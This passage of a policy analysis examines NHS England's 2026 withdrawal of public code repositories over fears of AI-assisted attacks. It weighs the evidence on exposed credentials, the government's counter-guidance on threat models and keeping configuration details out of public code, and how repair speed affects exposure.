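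An attacker can give Mythos the archived code, so it makes little difference whether the model has kept its own copies of the repositories, as Eden also suggests it probably has. Useful copies are unlikely, since models mostly memorise text that appears many times in their training data.

### Attacks on the running service

The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), which campaigns for publicly funded software to be open, objects that attackers can study the NHS's running systems without the source code. Its *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026) lists interfaces, shared components and binaries (the compiled programs people receive) as things they can study. Eden goes further, saying that AI tools are "just as effective" against closed software.

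FSFE is right that closing the source code doesn't stop such attacks, but Eden's claim goes beyond the evidence. Newer models can find many flaws in compiled programs, but a hospital booking website doesn't give visitors its whole program. Most of the code runs on the health service's computers, and an outsider sees only the pages it sends back. The source code would show how the service handles requests that an outsider might never think of making.

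Nobody has published an experiment that gives the same agent the same live service with and without its source code, so we don't know how much the code would help an attacker. The closest evidence is AISI's test on its own research platform, where reading the source code and exploring a running copy had different strengths. An attacker who could do both would probably do better than one who could do only one.

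### Harmless files and live passwords

Most of the withdrawn code probably couldn't help an attacker. Eden says the NHS repositories are mostly data sets, guidance, research tools and web page designs. List looked through the wider government archive, found web code, statistical scripts and some server software, and described it as "flotsam and jetsam". In a 2004 study of public federal datasets, RAND similarly judged that very few were both useful to an attacker and hard to find elsewhere.

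Eden's best example is the NHS Covid contact-tracing app, which ran on millions of phones and was an obvious target for hostile states. The NHS published its code, design and documentation, and Eden says this caused no security incidents. This shows that a sensitive national service can publish its code safely. But many experts examined the app because it was a prominent project, so it is weaker evidence that publishing is safe for a small internal tool that nobody has looked at for three years.

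More recent evidence weakens the assumption that public code is harmless. The security company ControlPlane examined 349 public codebases from 33 UK public bodies and found vulnerabilities, exposed credentials or similar problems in two thirds of them, Kobie reports. *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code* (Lojo, 2026), which appears to describe the same research, reports more than 100 serious flaws. ControlPlane's researcher, Chris Nesbitt-Smith, used Claude Opus and Sonnet, which attackers can also use. The combined figure doesn't give the rate for NHS England, but its code would have to be unusually clean to have no such problems.

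In the worst case that Kobie describes, the Planning Inspectorate, which decides planning appeals, published a working login credential. It stayed visible for 18 months and gave access to all the organisation's SharePoint sites, where staff keep documents. Someone who found it might have obtained internal files without exploiting a software flaw.

A private repository would have kept that credential from most outsiders. But making the repository private after 18 months would not have stopped anyone who had already copied the credential from using it, so the Planning Inspectorate needed to cancel it. The case supports checking code before publication and scanning it afterwards. It would support keeping code private only if nobody could be relied on to do either.

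### The loss of outside scrutiny

Closing code also makes it harder for outsiders to find and report mistakes, which Nesbitt-Smith's work shows they do. But the credential was public for 18 months, so openness doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a problem quickly, or that the first person to notice it will be friendly.

AI makes this loss smaller, because a public body can use it to scan its own private code. By 1 December the government's AI trial had found more than 1,300 flaws across 18 departments, according to iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws* (2026). Outsiders add extra time, different methods and a willingness to embarrass the owner. Nobody has published a count of the flaws that outsiders reported in NHS England's repositories before May, so the loss is as hard to measure as the benefit of hiding the code.

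Hiding the code also causes losses unrelated to security. Health bodies reuse NHS England's code to avoid paying for the same work twice, and its repositories include components for NHS websites. Eden adds that tens of thousands of NHS web pages refer to the repositories and might need correcting. By Swire's reasoning, disclosure is most useful when a system has many outside users. That is true of shared web components but hardly true of an internal script that one hospital team uses.

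### The government's answer

On 14 May, three days after the deadline for closing the code, the Government Digital Service (GDS) and the technology ministry published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. They didn't name NHS England, but they mentioned recent reports of organisations restricting access to code because of AI and called their advice an alternative to "blanket closure".

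GDS and the ministry accept part of NHS England's argument. They say publishing code can "modestly reduce attacker uncertainty" and speed up analysis, and that AI may increase this effect. But they think the danger comes mainly from the weaknesses themselves and from slow repairs, which publication doesn't cause. They attribute this view to user research and cite no experiment that measures the effect of publishing code, so "modestly" is a judgement, though a reasonable one.

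They keep openness as the default and allow exceptions. A team that wants to close a repository must write a short threat model that states who the attacker is, what publication adds, and how harm could realistically follow. The exception must be narrow and limited in time, and someone must approve it again periodically. The two policies start from opposite assumptions:

| | NHS England's SDLC-8 | Government guidance |
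|---|---|---|
| Default | Private | Public |
| What a team has to justify | Keeping code public | Closing it |
| Reason required | An explicit and exceptional need | A specific, credible route to harm |
| End date | None, only "temporary" | Set for each exception |

The threat model is a good test because it separates cases that SDLC-8 treats alike. A team would struggle to explain how publishing the code for web page buttons could cause harm, but it could explain that a fraudster would read fraud-detection code and stay just within its rules. The government's older Service Standard already gave fraud protection as an example of code that might stay closed.

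The guidance also bans passwords and keys from all repositories, public or private. Under the guidance, public repositories should also leave out details that would make an attack materially easier, such as the names of internal machines, ranges of network addresses, the addresses of administrators' pages, and security thresholds, such as the number of failed logins that triggers an alarm.

GDS therefore separates a program's logic from the details of where it runs. For example, a clinic's booking system might have code that checks whether an appointment is free and a settings file that names the database server. The clinic could publish the code and keep the settings file private. This deals with much of NHS England's concern about configuration details without closing the whole program. It takes care, though, because repositories keep old versions, so a server's name deleted from the current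 file is still visible in the history and in any existing copies.

Before making a repository and its system public, a team must also meet a minimum standard. The standard requires a named owner, a way for outsiders to report flaws, automatic scanning, and agreed deadlines for fixing serious vulnerabilities. If a team can't maintain a system safely, GDS wants leaders to provide the staff or shut the system down. They may use the exception for closing code only once the system meets the standard.

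This last rule is too strict if it applies to emergencies. A team that has just learned of a serious flaw and needs two weeks to fix it has a good reason to hide the relevant code until then, even if its scanning tools are poor. GDS worries that such closures become permanent. Staff stop keeping the code fit to publish, so reopening it takes more and more work.

In October the government also ordered dozens of official websites offline after warnings about a flaw (McElroy, 2026, *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings*). Taking a website down is much more disruptive than hiding its code, but it stops people from attacking the site.

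### Hiding flaws and fixing them

Both sides agree that publishing code can save an attacker time. How much that matters depends on how quickly the owner fixes flaws. In an invented example, an attacker and an NHS team start looking for the same flaw on the same day. The attacker finds it in 10 days with the source code and 30 days without it.

| Time the team takes to find and fix the flaw | Days exposed if the code is public | Days exposed if it is private |
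|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 0 | 0 |
| 20 days | 10 | 0 |
| 200 days | 190 | 170 |

Closing the code makes no difference to the fastest team. It completely protects the middle team, which is the best case for a temporary closure. It reduces the slowest team's exposure by only about a tenth. Cutting that team's repair time to 20 days would reduce its exposure from 190 days to 10, even with the code public.

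Closure also must not slow repairs. If the slowest team relaxed because its code was private, or missed a report from an outsider, and took 220 days instead of 200, it would again be exposed for 190 days, cancelling the benefit. GDS warns about this kind of false security. Closing everything by default gives the most help to teams that would have fixed their flaws fairly soon anyway.

### The position in November 2026

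In *Public code does not stay public by itself*, Näder (2026), writing for FSFE on 23 November, found no sign that NHS England had reversed its policy after the government's guidance. At least 152 more repositories from four NHS-related organisations had disappeared from their public addresses since the start of September. About a third of those organisations' repositories had disappeared since May, including code for vaccinations and screening, and documentation for standards that let different health systems exchange data.

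FSFE opposes the policy, but the count comes from Jonty's public list, which anyone can check. Some repositories may have moved instead of closing. The overall share also casts doubt on the highest estimate from May, which was 850. If the four organisations originally had about 1,287 repositories, a third would be roughly 430, about half that estimate. The higher figure may have covered more organisations, or NHS England may have reopened some of the code.

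By then, the "temporary" restriction had lasted 28 weeks. Two thirds of the repositories were still public, so NHS England had either granted many exemptions or not finished applying its rule. Kimmich and John explain that GDS's standards apply across government but are enforced inconsistently, and that NHS England has considerable independence.

Eden made a freedom of information request for the discussions behind the decision. Kimmich and John's article in September mentions the request but no reply. The documents could show whether Harbuz's findings concerned the NHS's own code or shared components, and whether anyone at NHS England weighed the benefits of closing the code against the drawbacks. Without them, outsiders have to judge the decision from a leaked note and a few sentences from a spokesperson.

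### Harm prevented or caused

There is no public record of an attack on the NHS that used its published code, or of one that succeeded because the closure kept an outsider from reporting a flaw. *NHS England Restricts Open-Source Code Access Over AI Vulnerability Fears*, an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, classes the episode as a hazard with no reported harm. This is weak evidence, because the entry is an AI-written summary of early news reports and an attack prevented by the closure would leave no trace.

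Comparing the closed repositories with the open ones wouldn't settle the question either, because NHS England didn't choose which to close at random. It could learn much more by testing its own services. Staff could give one AI agent a test copy of a service and another the same copy with the source code, then count the serious flaws each finds. If the second agent found far more, that would justify closing the code of similar services until staff had fixed the flaws. If the results were about the same, NHS England could reopen most of its code with little worry.

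### Diagrams that were never public

The arguments against NHS England mostly don't apply to a network diagram that a county has always kept private. Nobody has an archive of it, outside developers don't reuse it, and volunteers aren't checking it for mistakes. An attacker can't see most of the layout from the internet, though they may work out much of it after breaking in. The diagram consists largely of machine names and address ranges, which GDS tells teams to leave out of public code even though it defends openness. So a county could agree with all of GDS's recommendations and still refuse to publish its diagram.

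SDLC-8 also concerned publication, not staff use of AI. An organisation can still have a model review a private repository under a business contract, and Digital Health News reports that NHS England is giving Microsoft's Copilot to 505,000 staff. A county that cites the NHS closures as a reason to keep its diagram out of an approved AI service would be relying on a decision about publication.

A county could still ask the three questions in GDS's threat model before giving a diagram to an AI provider: who might get hold of it, what it would add to what they could already find out, and how harm would follow. A private diagram is much more likely to add a lot than code that has been on GitHub for years, so the choice of provider matters more.
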